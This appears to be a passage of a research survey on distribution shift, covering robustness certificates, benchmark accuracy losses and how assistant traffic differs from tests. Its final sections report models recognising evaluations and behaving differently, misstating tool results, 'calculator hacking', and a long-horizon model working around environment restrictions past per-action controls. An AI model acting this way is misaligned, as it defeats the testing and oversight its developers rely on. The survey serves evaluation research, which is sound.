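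R(Q) ≤ [a × √R(P) + √(1 − a²) × √(1 − R(P))]²

It holds as long as a is at least √R(P). Leaving out sampling error, it gives these limits:

| Source failure rate | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 20.4% | 26.4% | 39.7% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 5.7% | 14.0% |
| 0.01% | 0.65% | 2.3% | 8.4% |

In the hypothetical breakdown of the assistant's prompts, the Hellinger distance is 0.071, which gives a limit of 4.0%. Total variation gives a limit of 6%, and the actual rate is 2%. Unlike KL sets, Hellinger sets can include cases that never occur under P. For example, if 5% of prompts in use are in Swahili and none of the test prompts are, the distance is about 0.16 and the limit is 10.2%. The actual rate would be 5.95% if the assistant failed on every Swahili prompt.

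Weber and colleagues computed certificates that hold with 99% confidence for an image classifier on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and for language models that classify reviews or determine whether one sentence follows from another. They describe the ImageNet result as the first non-vacuous certificate of its kind at that scale. In a small artificial comparison, the Wasserstein certificate of Sinha and colleagues quickly became vacuous as the shift grew, and looser as the network got larger. Weber and colleagues' Hellinger certificate hardly depended on the network's size.

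To check the certificates, Weber and colleagues generated 100,000 random changes in the mix of classes for an image dataset and a review dataset. The measured errors stayed within the limits, usually by a wide margin, because random changes seldom resemble the worst case.

The certificate was much tighter in an experiment where colour predicted the class of a handwritten digit during training and the colours were swapped in the target data. A classifier that relies entirely on colour makes no errors on the source data and misclassifies every swapped image. If 10% of the target images are swapped, the Hellinger distance is 0.23 and the certificate gives 10%, which is the true error. The bound can be exact here because the classifier fails on every new case.

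In these experiments, the testers knew the distance because they had constructed the shift. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the Hellinger distance from samples remains largely an open problem. Their ImageNet certificate therefore gives a bound for each radius, but no way to tell which radius covers the photographs users will submit.

### Whether the same objectives improve training

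A bound that is too loose to serve as a guarantee can still suggest a good training method, and importance weighting is the obvious candidate. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) tested it on networks large enough to fit all their training data.

One study trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often the network answered "dog". After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had largely disappeared. Networks with 17 different weightings agreed on 82% of test images on average, while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%. The language model BERT behaved similarly on a task of recognizing paraphrases. However, the effect took more than 100 passes to settle, and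 developers usually train BERT on such tasks for three or four passes.

The form of the loss helps explain this. For an example that the network classifies correctly with a high score s, the usual loss is about exp(−s). Multiplying that loss by 256 has the same effect as lowering the score by ln(256), or about 5.5. A network that classifies every training example correctly can keep reducing its loss by increasing all its scores, and a difference of 5.5 matters less as they grow. For simple linear networks, theorists have proved that the boundary between the classes eventually depends only on where the training examples lie, regardless of how the examples are weighted.

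Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples of one class had a lasting effect on the network's answers, but weighting the loss to compensate for a class imbalance did not. Some of the effect of weighting returned when they added an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, or batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not restore it.

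Later work supports and refines this finding. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain mathematically why the effect of the weights fades, based on the kinds of solution that gradient descent favours. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated several of the experiments with consistent results. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) adds that the weights can still matter when training stops after a limited number of steps, but that how much an L2 penalty or batch normalization helps depends on settings unrelated to the weights. These findings don't affect the use of weights to estimate a finished network's target error.

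Group-based robust training has the same problem. Developers divide the training data into known groups and minimize the average loss of the worst group instead of the overall average. If the network fits every training example, the loss is close to zero in every group, so there is almost no loss left to reduce. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that the method therefore needs a strong L2 penalty or early stopping. With either, it raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task.

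Much of that gain may come from correcting an imbalance between groups. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022) matched the best specialized methods by removing or reweighting examples until the classes or groups were equally common. This agrees with Byrd and Lipton's result for removing examples. In the group experiments, the training data contained every group in the test, so the results provide little evidence about how a model performs when users bring a kind of case that the developers never collected.

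## How models fare under shifts found in real data

Researchers measure the effect of real shifts by leaving whole hospitals, regions or years out of the training data and testing the model on them. Accuracy can fall by more than 20 percentage points, and specialized training methods have rarely prevented this. Most of the results date from 2020 to 2023 and come from networks far smaller than today's, so the exact accuracies are out of date.

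### Measured losses of accuracy

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets, each divided into domains such as hospitals, cameras or countries. In some datasets, the test domains never occur in the training data. In others, the same domains occur in both, and the score is the model's accuracy on the domain where it does worst. The table gives results for standard networks of the time on six of the ten datasets.

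| Task | Shift or comparison | Accuracy without the shift | Accuracy with the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue images | New hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Identifying the altered gene in images of cells | New experiments | 39.8% | 29.9% |
| Classifying land use in satellite images | Later years, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Completing computer code | New code repositories | 75.4% | 67.9% |
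| Detecting toxic comments | Worst demographic group instead of the average | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Predicting star ratings from reviews | New users, 10th percentile instead of the average | 71.9% | 53.8% |

Comparing source accuracy with target accuracy can overstate the effect of a shift, because the target cases may be harder. For example, wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes individual heads harder to detect in photographs. For the cell and satellite images, Koh and colleagues therefore compared a model trained only on source data with one trained on a mixture of source and target data, testing both on the target. The model trained on the mixture did much better, so the shift itself caused the difference.

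The figures for comments and reviews compare average performance with performance on a group for which the model does poorly, so they also include differences that exist without any shift. In the reviews data, accuracy varied between users by a similar amount whether or not the users were new.

For WILDS, Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops in performance and left out several real shifts that caused little or no loss. One was the shift between categories of Amazon products, which Ben-David and colleagues had used in their experiment. In another excluded dataset, on police stops in New York, accuracy differed greatly between racial groups and locations. Training only on the groups with the lowest accuracy didn't reduce these differences, so a shift was not the cause. WILDS therefore shows that real shifts can greatly reduce performance, but it can't be used to estimate how often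 they do.

Shifts can also interact. On the satellite images, the difference between regions appeared only when the images came from later years, so testing either shift alone would not have revealed it. Other benchmarks focus on particular kinds of shift or data. *Wild-Time* (2022) covers gradual change over time in portraits, hospital records and news, and *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* provides 15 tasks from fields such as finance and healthcare.

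### Specialized training against ordinary training

Koh and colleagues also tried three methods designed for shifts. CORAL makes the averages and covariances of the network's features match across domains. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features for which the same linear classifier is best in every domain. The third method was group-based robust training. On the tumour images, ordinary training reached 70.3% accuracy and the three methods reached 59.5% to 68.4%, although repeated runs of each varied by 6 to 8 points.

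The exception was the comment dataset, where the training data already contained the worst group. Group-based training raised accuracy on that group from 56% to 70%, still far below the ordinary model's average accuracy of 92.2%.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training methods, including ordinary training, on seven image datasets, using a testbed called DomainBed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one domain at a time, such as cartoons, and trained on the others. They gave every method the same network, the same random changes to the training images and 20 random choices of settings. They trained 45,900 networks in total. Ordinary training had an average accuracy of 67.0%, and the best specialized method, CORAL, had 67.2%.

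Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four of the datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit a larger network, stronger alterations of the training images, careful tuning and, on one dataset, more training data. They add that specialized methods might also improve with these techniques, so their result doesn't refute the earlier papers, but it does show that an advantage over a weak baseline is little evidence that a method works.

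A developer without target data has to choose the settings by some measure of performance on the source. On Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset in which the relation between a digit's colour and its label varies between domains, this choice mattered more than the training method:

| Training method | Settings chosen by source accuracy | Settings chosen by target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.0% | 58.5% |
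| IRM | 51.8% | 70.2% |

IRM could produce a much better model, but selecting models by source accuracy did not find it. A model that relies on colour does well on the source, so this method favours the models that will fail.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a pattern that the divergence bounds don't predict. They trained thousands of models, tested each on a source and a target, and plotted target accuracy against source accuracy. On many shifts the points lay almost exactly on a straight line, even though accuracy was well below its source level on the target.

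The trend is closest to a straight line on the probit scale, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. R² is the share of the variation in target accuracy that the line accounts for, and it equals 1 when the fit is perfect.

| Source and target | R² |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a new collection gathered in a similar way | 0.997 |
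| ImageNet and a new collection gathered in a similar way | 0.996 |
| Satellite images and later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras and new cameras, pre-trained models | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras and new cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 and the same images with random noise | 0.44 |

On the new CIFAR-10 collection, old methods such as nearest neighbours lay on the same line as neural networks. More source data or longer training only moved a model along the line. An additive bound only limits the gap between source and target accuracy, so it predicts target accuracy precisely only when the two are nearly equal.

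If testers have labelled target results for 50 models, they can fit the line and use it to predict the next model's target accuracy from its source accuracy. If the line passes through zero with a slope of 0.7 on the probit scale, a model with 95% accuracy on the source should reach about 87.5% on the target, and one with 99% should reach about 94.8%. Researchers also measure a model's effective robustness, which is how far it lies above the line for models trained only on source data.

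Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model. Two equally common classes have normally distributed inputs around opposite centres, with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α, moves them in opposite directions by β along a random line, and multiplies the standard deviation by γ. For a linear classifier:

probit(target accuracy) = (α/γ) × probit(source accuracy) + [β/(γσ)] × cos(θ)

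Here θ is the angle between the classifier's weights and the random direction. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, so the cosine is close to 0 and every classifier lies near a line of slope α/γ. With 10,000 dimensions, β/(γσ) = 1 and a slope of 0.7, the prediction of 87.5% has a 95% chance of being within about half a percentage point of the true value.

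If a shift of the same size instead happens in the worst direction for this classifier, the cosine is −1 and target accuracy is only 56%. The precise prediction depends on the shift's direction being unrelated to the classifier. A guarantee over all shifts of that size would have to allow for accuracy as low as 56%.

### Where the line fails

For the tumour images, accuracy at the original hospitals and accuracy at the new hospital don't follow a precise line. Models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance level) to 95% at the new one. The range remained wide when Miller and colleagues averaged ten training runs of each model. Strongly altering the training images narrowed the range but didn't eliminate it.

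The poor fit for random noise on CIFAR-10 agrees with the theory, which requires the covariance of the inputs to keep its shape. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

Pre-training on other data sometimes changes the line that relates a model's accuracy on the original test set to its accuracy on shifted data. After fine-tuning, models pre-trained on ImageNet followed the ordinary line on CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, but a different one on the wildlife-camera images. Models that classified CIFAR-10 images without fine-tuning on that dataset also departed from the ordinary line, and lost less accuracy on the new collection. Miller and colleagues suggest that pre-training data can contain information about the coming shift. Pre-training also makes the source distribution harder to define, because the original test set no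 longer represents all the data the model learned from. A line fitted to older models may therefore mispredict a pre-trained model's accuracy on shifted data.

The choice of benchmark also affects which training methods appear to work. If source accuracy and target accuracy always rise together, the best strategy is to maximize source accuracy, and a method that gives up some of it to avoid an unreliable cue will look worse. In Colored MNIST, where the unreliable cue is colour, such a method can do better. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in the other six DomainBed datasets, the domain probably has no bearing on the correct label. DomainBed's average is therefore stronger evidence about changes in how images look than about cues that stop working.

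### Changes in inputs and changes in labels

A fall in accuracy doesn't reveal whether the inputs or the correct answers have changed. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) separates the two with a third distribution, S, which favours inputs that are common under both P and Q. Its density is proportional to p(x)q(x)/[p(x) + q(x)]. The method changes one thing at a time:

1. It moves the inputs from P to S and keeps the source labels.
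2. It keeps the inputs at S and replaces the source labels with target labels.
3. It moves the inputs from S to Q and keeps the target labels.

Suppose the failure rate is 18% under P and rises to 19%, 27% and 28% after the three steps. The change in labels accounts for 8 of the 10 points and the changes in inputs for 2. The method must compare labels only on shared inputs, because P provides no labels for inputs that occur only under Q. It also needs some labelled target cases. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) instead provides comparable statistics for shifts in the inputs, in the labels and in the relation between them.

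Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this decomposition to tabular data from the US census and traffic records. They tested 22 algorithms in more than 86,000 configurations. The last row of the table below is an artificial shift, made by changing the proportions of younger and older people.

| Prediction task and shift | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to changed labels | R² of the accuracy line |
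|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.191 |
| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.371 |
| Length of taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.511 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.379 |
| Severity of accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.038 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.749 |
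| Income, younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.841 |

Liu and colleagues examined 169 source-target pairs in which performance fell by more than 8 points. They attribute most of the fall to changed labels in 80% of these pairs according to their introduction, but in 87.2% according to their results section. The two shifts that were mostly changes in inputs had the straightest accuracy lines. But the share due to labels doesn't fully explain how well a line fits, since a line fit the taxi data much better than the accident data. They plotted ordinary accuracies, so their R² values are not strictly comparable with Miller's.

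This is a problem for methods that assume covariate shift. For the move from California to Puerto Rico, perfect importance weights would predict roughly 1 of the 10 points of lost accuracy. The problem may not show up on popular benchmarks. Liu and colleagues trained models on the largest demographic group in five standard datasets and tested them on the smallest. The models did nearly as well as models trained for the smallest group, so the relationship between inputs and labels changes much less between these groups than it does between places.

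The cause is often a variable missing from the data. Liu and colleagues suspected that knowledge of English affects income differently in Puerto Rico. When they added English proficiency from the original census survey, the fall in accuracy shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 points. The same variable made no significant difference for a move from California to South Dakota. Adding variables therefore helps only if testers know which one matters for a given target.

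A small amount of well-chosen target data also helped. Liu and colleagues identified the people for whom the labels had changed most, mainly graduates in certain professions. Adding 250 labelled cases from this group improved predictions more than adding 250 random cases from Puerto Rico.

These findings may not apply equally to images and text. Liu and colleagues expect changed labels to be less common in such data, because a picture or passage usually contains most of what people need to label it. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) tries to add this kind of context to tables by using language models to encode each row along with background information that may compensate for missing variables. It considers 7,650 shifts between places.

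### The size of real shifts

A robust guarantee covers shifts up to a chosen radius, and measured accuracies give a lower limit on the radius needed to cover a real shift. Recording only whether each answer was right can't increase KL divergence, so the divergence between P and Q is at least the divergence between the model's two failure rates. The table applies this to three measured shifts and compares the actual failure rate with the worst-case limit for a KL radius of 0.1 nats. *TAFFY* (2026), a model for tabular data, treats that radius as a mild shift in its artificial examples.

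| Shift | Failure rate, source | Failure rate, target | Smallest possible KL radius | Limit at radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, new hospital | 6.8% | 29.7% | 0.24 | 20.5% |
| Code, new repositories | 24.6% | 32.1% | 0.014 | 45% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 18.6% | 28.2% | 0.027 | 38% |

A radius of 0.1 gives limits well above the actual failure rates for the code and income shifts, but it fails for the new hospital. No single radius suits all three. The true distances may also be far larger than these minimums.

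Miller's results for the tumour images raise the minimum radius further. Some models went from 5% errors to about 50%, which requires a radius of at least 0.83 nats. P and Q are the same for every model tested on these hospitals, so an uncertainty set that contains the new hospital must be at least this large. For any model with 5% errors on the source, the limit is then 50% or more, which is far too pessimistic for the models that stayed at 5%.

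Robust training has not done well on real shifts either. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, its ranking varied greatly between shifts, and robust training improved when they used target data to choose its settings. The 2025 revision of the study, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, reports that robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and the choice of settings mattered more than the uncertainty set or its radius. This is evidence against using uncertainty sets to guide training, but it doesn't affect the validity of a worst-case limit for a finished model.

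### What a regularity offers instead of a guarantee

A theorem holds whenever its assumptions do, but nobody knows exactly when models' accuracies on the original and shifted data will fall on a straight line. Rosenfeld and Garg similarly point out that anyone who uses a method that estimates target accuracy from unlabelled data assumes that whatever made it work on past shifts will also hold for the next one. They found that these estimates, which are often too high, were less accurate the more a shift reduced the model's accuracy.

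Regularities are still useful for choosing between models and deciding where to collect labels. They can also support a statistical guarantee if testers treat each domain as a single test case. In the wildlife dataset, Koh and colleagues divided 323 cameras at random between training and testing, so the test cameras come from the same population as the training cameras. If a developer sets a minimum accuracy and a model reaches it on every one of 300 randomly chosen cameras not used in training, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that the model will miss that minimum on less than about 1% of cameras from the same population. This guarantee doesn't require measuring the distance between distributions or making assumptions about labels.

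The number of domains is usually much smaller. The tumour dataset has only five hospitals, and even if a model passed at five new ones, the failure rate among hospitals could still be as high as 45%. The guarantee also covers only new domains from the population the developer sampled. Koh and colleagues chose their ten datasets because they showed large drops in performance, so the datasets aren't a random sample of shifts in general.

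## How the use of general-purpose models departs from their tests

People bring requests of almost any kind to assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The mix of requests changes within months, partly because of the assistants themselves. Developers have measured some of this by classifying millions of conversations and comparing real conversations with their tests.

### The changing mix of requests

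*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. According to OpenAI, the study covered 1.5 million conversations, and ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary from the United Nations University, reports that users asked for information or advice in 49% of messages, told the model to perform a task in 40%, and expressed themselves in the other 11%. It also reports that only 4.2% of messages concerned programming.

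Claude users program more than ChatGPT users. Anthropic (2026) classified conversations by their main output in the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Code and technical work was the main output of about a sixth of conversations, excluding those in Claude Code, a separate programming tool. The ChatGPT and Claude studies use different categories and dates, so their figures are only roughly comparable, but a test set that matched ChatGPT's traffic would probably contain too little programming to represent Claude's.

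The mix also changes over time. For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations from 5 to 12 February. The news site The Decoder reports that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of traffic on the Claude.ai website, down from 24% three months earlier. No ten tasks made up more than 19% of traffic in February, so the combined share of November's top ten fell by at least 5 percentage points. The total variation distance between the November and February mixes is therefore at least 0.05. According to the trade outlet PPC Land, one cause was that programming moved from the website to Anthropic's interface for other software, where Claude Code had grown.

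Some changes are much faster. Anthropic found that personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, so the total variation distance between weekday and weekend use is at least about 0.15. If testers sampled only on weekdays, the total variation bound for weekends would be at least about 15%. On 14 April, just before the US tax deadline, tax requests were eight times as common as on an average day in May, so a cap on the density ratio between the two would have to be at least 8. Testers can prepare for such cycles by sampling throughout the year.

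Topic shares don't show changes in how people make the same request. For a blog post or article, the median chat conversation with Claude takes 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session contains a single human prompt. On Anthropic's 1-to-5 scale of how much the model decides for itself, Claude Code sessions score an average of 0.37 points higher than chats. About two-thirds of that difference comes from people delegating more of the same task, and the rest from a different mix of outputs. A test set could therefore contain the right share of blog posts and still not represent how people ask for them. The difference matters more as use moves towards agentic sessions, in which the model takes many actions with little supervision. Anthropic says most use of Claude was still conversational a year earlier.

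### How easily models tell tests from use

Language models can often recognize that a conversation is a test, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its failure rate in testing will be lower than in use.

Needham and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use, which *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) summarizes and extends. Needham's team asked nine leading models whether each of 1,000 transcripts, collected from 61 sources, came from a test or from real use. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best results were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts.

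The 2026 benchmark has 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones, and includes tests that developers use in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues wrote or collected 20 questions about whether a transcript is a test, and chose up to five for each model based on how well the questions worked on a fifth of the transcripts. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their predecessors.

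These scores depend on which question the model is asked. When GPT-5.4 was asked about the motive behind transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work, it nearly always answered that the motive was practical, but when asked where the same transcripts came from, it usually chose "benchmark". Among real transcripts, 11% of the variation in scores was explained by which model wrote them, and this would be zero if the scores reflected only the difference between tests and use. A model might also answer dishonestly, and Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested for this.

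In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI found a much sharper separation in real ChatGPT traffic. They had separate copies of GPT-5.2 classify transcripts that GPT-5.2 had produced in tests and in use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for "metagaming", meaning thoughts about how someone might be overseeing or scoring its work.

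| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (covert pursuit of unwanted goals) | 99.99% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) | 100% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 29.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% | 0.8% |
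| MonorepoBench (private programming tasks) | 99.51% | 16.9% |

The classifier relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. Most of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

These detection rates and the definitions of the distances imply a lower limit on how far tests are from use, though neither paper reports this result. GPT-5.2 classifies at least 98.9% of transcripts in every group of tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real transcripts, so the total variation distance is at least 0.935 and the bound based on it is nearly vacuous. As a source-target classifier, GPT-5.2 has a balanced error of about 3%, so the H-divergence is at least 1.87 out of a possible 2 for any class that contains an equally good classifier.

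An AUROC also gives a lower limit. Suppose that no cut-off on the score flags a share of tests more than J above the share of real transcripts it flags. The AUROC then can't exceed 1 − (1 − J)²/2. Since J is never larger than the total variation distance, solving for J gives:

TV ≥ 1 − √(2 × (1 − AUROC))

Apart from sampling error, the scores of 0.76 and 0.89 imply distances of at least 0.31 and 0.53 between the transcripts in that benchmark.

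Reweighting the tests would hardly help. Even in the group of tests that GPT-5.2 recognized least often, it classified only 1.1% of transcripts as real use, and that 1.1% would have to represent 94.6% of traffic. The second moment of the weights would then be at least 81, so 1,000 such tests would have an effective sample size of at most about 12.

Some of these cues, such as a file name, may matter as little to the quality of the answers as the date stamp in the earlier example, but they become relevant if a model uses them to recognize a test and then behaves differently. OpenAI states that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal signals of test awareness and its safety-related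 behaviour changed.

A model's written reasoning reveals only part of this awareness. In the scheming tests, GPT-5.2 wrote in 26.8% of cases that it was being evaluated, but when asked to classify the transcripts, it labelled nearly all of them as tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared 200 test prompts with 200 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. A linear classifier could tell the two sets apart using a model's internal activations, whatever the model's size or architecture, although it did worse than chance at some layers.

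### Tests built from real conversations

Developers can avoid most of these cues by testing on real conversations. In December 2025, researchers at OpenAI proposed removing the last answer from a real conversation and having a new model write another. Williams and colleagues use this method to forecast how often a model will misbehave after release. They sampled about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026, after automatically removing identifying information. A grading model checks the new model's answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad answers is the forecast, which the researchers later compare with the rate the same grading model finds in real traffic.

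GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of its own replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as in real traffic, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the two distributions are close. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues also found that replacing the last answer leaves traces of the model that wrote the earlier ones, and that these traces remained after they regenerated the last nine messages.

Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the actual rate. Where the rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. The table gives examples for GPT-5.4, as incidents per 100,000 answers.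 Williams and colleagues finalised these forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the results.

| Misbehaviour | Actual rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
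| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast was too low by a factor of 21 for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Assuming that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2 was a strong baseline. The forecasts beat it in 11 of 20 categories, but not on the average score the researchers had chosen beforehand. They were more useful for the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and had the smaller error in 8 of them.

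Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic. Comparing those results with GPT-5.4's answers to the older conversations isolates the effect of the change in traffic, because the model and the replay software are the same. The change in traffic alone would have caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5 in any category. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay software and the real product.

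This comparison measures how much a shift in use changed a fixed model's failure rates over a few months. A total variation distance of 0.05 would allow 5,000 extra failures per 100,000 answers, far more than any rate in the table. But the factor of 2.5 was observed in only 20 known categories and one pair of releases, and it could be larger next time. Older data also give worse forecasts. Forecasts based on WildChat, which dates from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent traffic.

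Agentic sessions are harder to replay because an unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools, and tested this on coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A third model saw a real session and a simulated one, and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated session in 11.6% of cases at first, but in 49.5% once the simulator had the original session, the matching code files, records of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

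Replays can also miss rare failures, such as one that occurs once in 10 million conversations when the sample contains only 1 million. For GPT-5.4, a sample of about 700,000 conversations could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour more common than about one in 35,000 conversations, if the automated audit finds every kind that occurs at least ten times in the sample. The study also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' software.

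A sample of past traffic cannot include uses that begin after it was taken. Williams and colleagues list new applications, third-party tools and world events as possible causes, and warn that their results are not evidence of robustness to a sudden change in what models can do. If a new capability creates a failure that no old conversation would trigger, sampling more old conversations won't reveal it.

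### Shifts that a model causes

Some new uses arise because of the model itself. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports on Anthropic's study of its own staff. Setting up, directing and supervising AI systems made up 10% of their interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 and 22% the following spring, so the total variation distance between the two distributions of sessions is at least 0.12. Capable AI agents probably caused much of this increase.

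The standard mathematical model of such feedback comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. Their example is a bank that predicts that a borrower may default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from using it. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the distribution it creates:

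PR(θ) = average over D(θ) of ℓ(z, θ)

Here z is a case. In ordinary learning the distribution stays fixed while developers compare models, but here each model has its own.

One of their examples shows what happens when developers respond by retraining. Suppose an event happens to 70% of a group when there are no predictions, and a model predicts 70%. People react to the prediction, and the rate rises to 74%. Developers retrain the model to predict 74%, and the rate rises to 74.8%. With further retraining, both numbers settle at 75%. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the distribution it creates. A stable model need not have the lowest performative risk. In this example, the model with the lowest risk under squared error predicts 83%, which raises the actual rate to about 77%. Its prediction is further from the actual rate than the stable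 model's, but individual outcomes are easier to predict at 77% than at 75%.

Retraining is guaranteed to settle on a single model only if the distribution responds weakly enough to changes in the model. Perdomo and colleagues call the distribution map D ε-sensitive if changing the parameters by some distance moves the distribution by at most ε times that distance, measured in Wasserstein distance. Let β be the maximum rate at which the slope of the loss can change, and let γ be the loss's minimum curvature in the parameters. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable model. Otherwise it can go back and forth between models forever. For example, if predicting 1 makes the outcome 0 and predicting 0 makes it 1, every retrained model is wrong as soon as the developers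 release it.

Sensitivity also gives a guarantee for a new model, θ′, that developers test on traffic from the old model, θ. If the loss has Lipschitz constant L as a function of the case, the Wasserstein bound derived earlier gives:

PR(θ′) ≤ risk of θ′ on D(θ) + L × ε × distance between θ and θ′

This covers the shift that the new model causes, but developers would need to know ε. Perdomo and colleagues expect the map D to be unknown in general, and estimating it for an assistant would require observing how users respond to many different models.

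The theory also assumes that a given model always creates the same distribution. But users of an assistant learn from experience, so the distribution can change while the model stays the same. The Decoder reports that people get better results from Claude the longer they have used it. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) removes the limit on ε and proves that a large family of algorithms converges to stability for any map D. But stability means only that retraining on current traffic would not improve the model, and a stable model may still fail often.

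*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the framework covers adversarial attacks, in which people change an input slightly to get a different output. For an assistant, this would include users who study its safeguards and reword their requests to get around them. Their prompts depend on the safeguards in use, so traffic from before a safeguard existed can't show how they will respond to it.

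### A long-running model in internal use

A model that acts for hours also creates many of its own inputs, because each action affects what it sees next. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use by staff, the model behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed.

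Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction in their computing environment. The new model often kept trying and sometimes found a way around the restriction. Controls that approve or block one action at a time can miss this, because each step may look acceptable even if the whole sequence is not. Because the new model continued where earlier ones had given up, it reached situations absent from the older models' records, even without unusual requests. Replaying those records would not reproduce these situations unless the new model could continue acting in a realistic environment.

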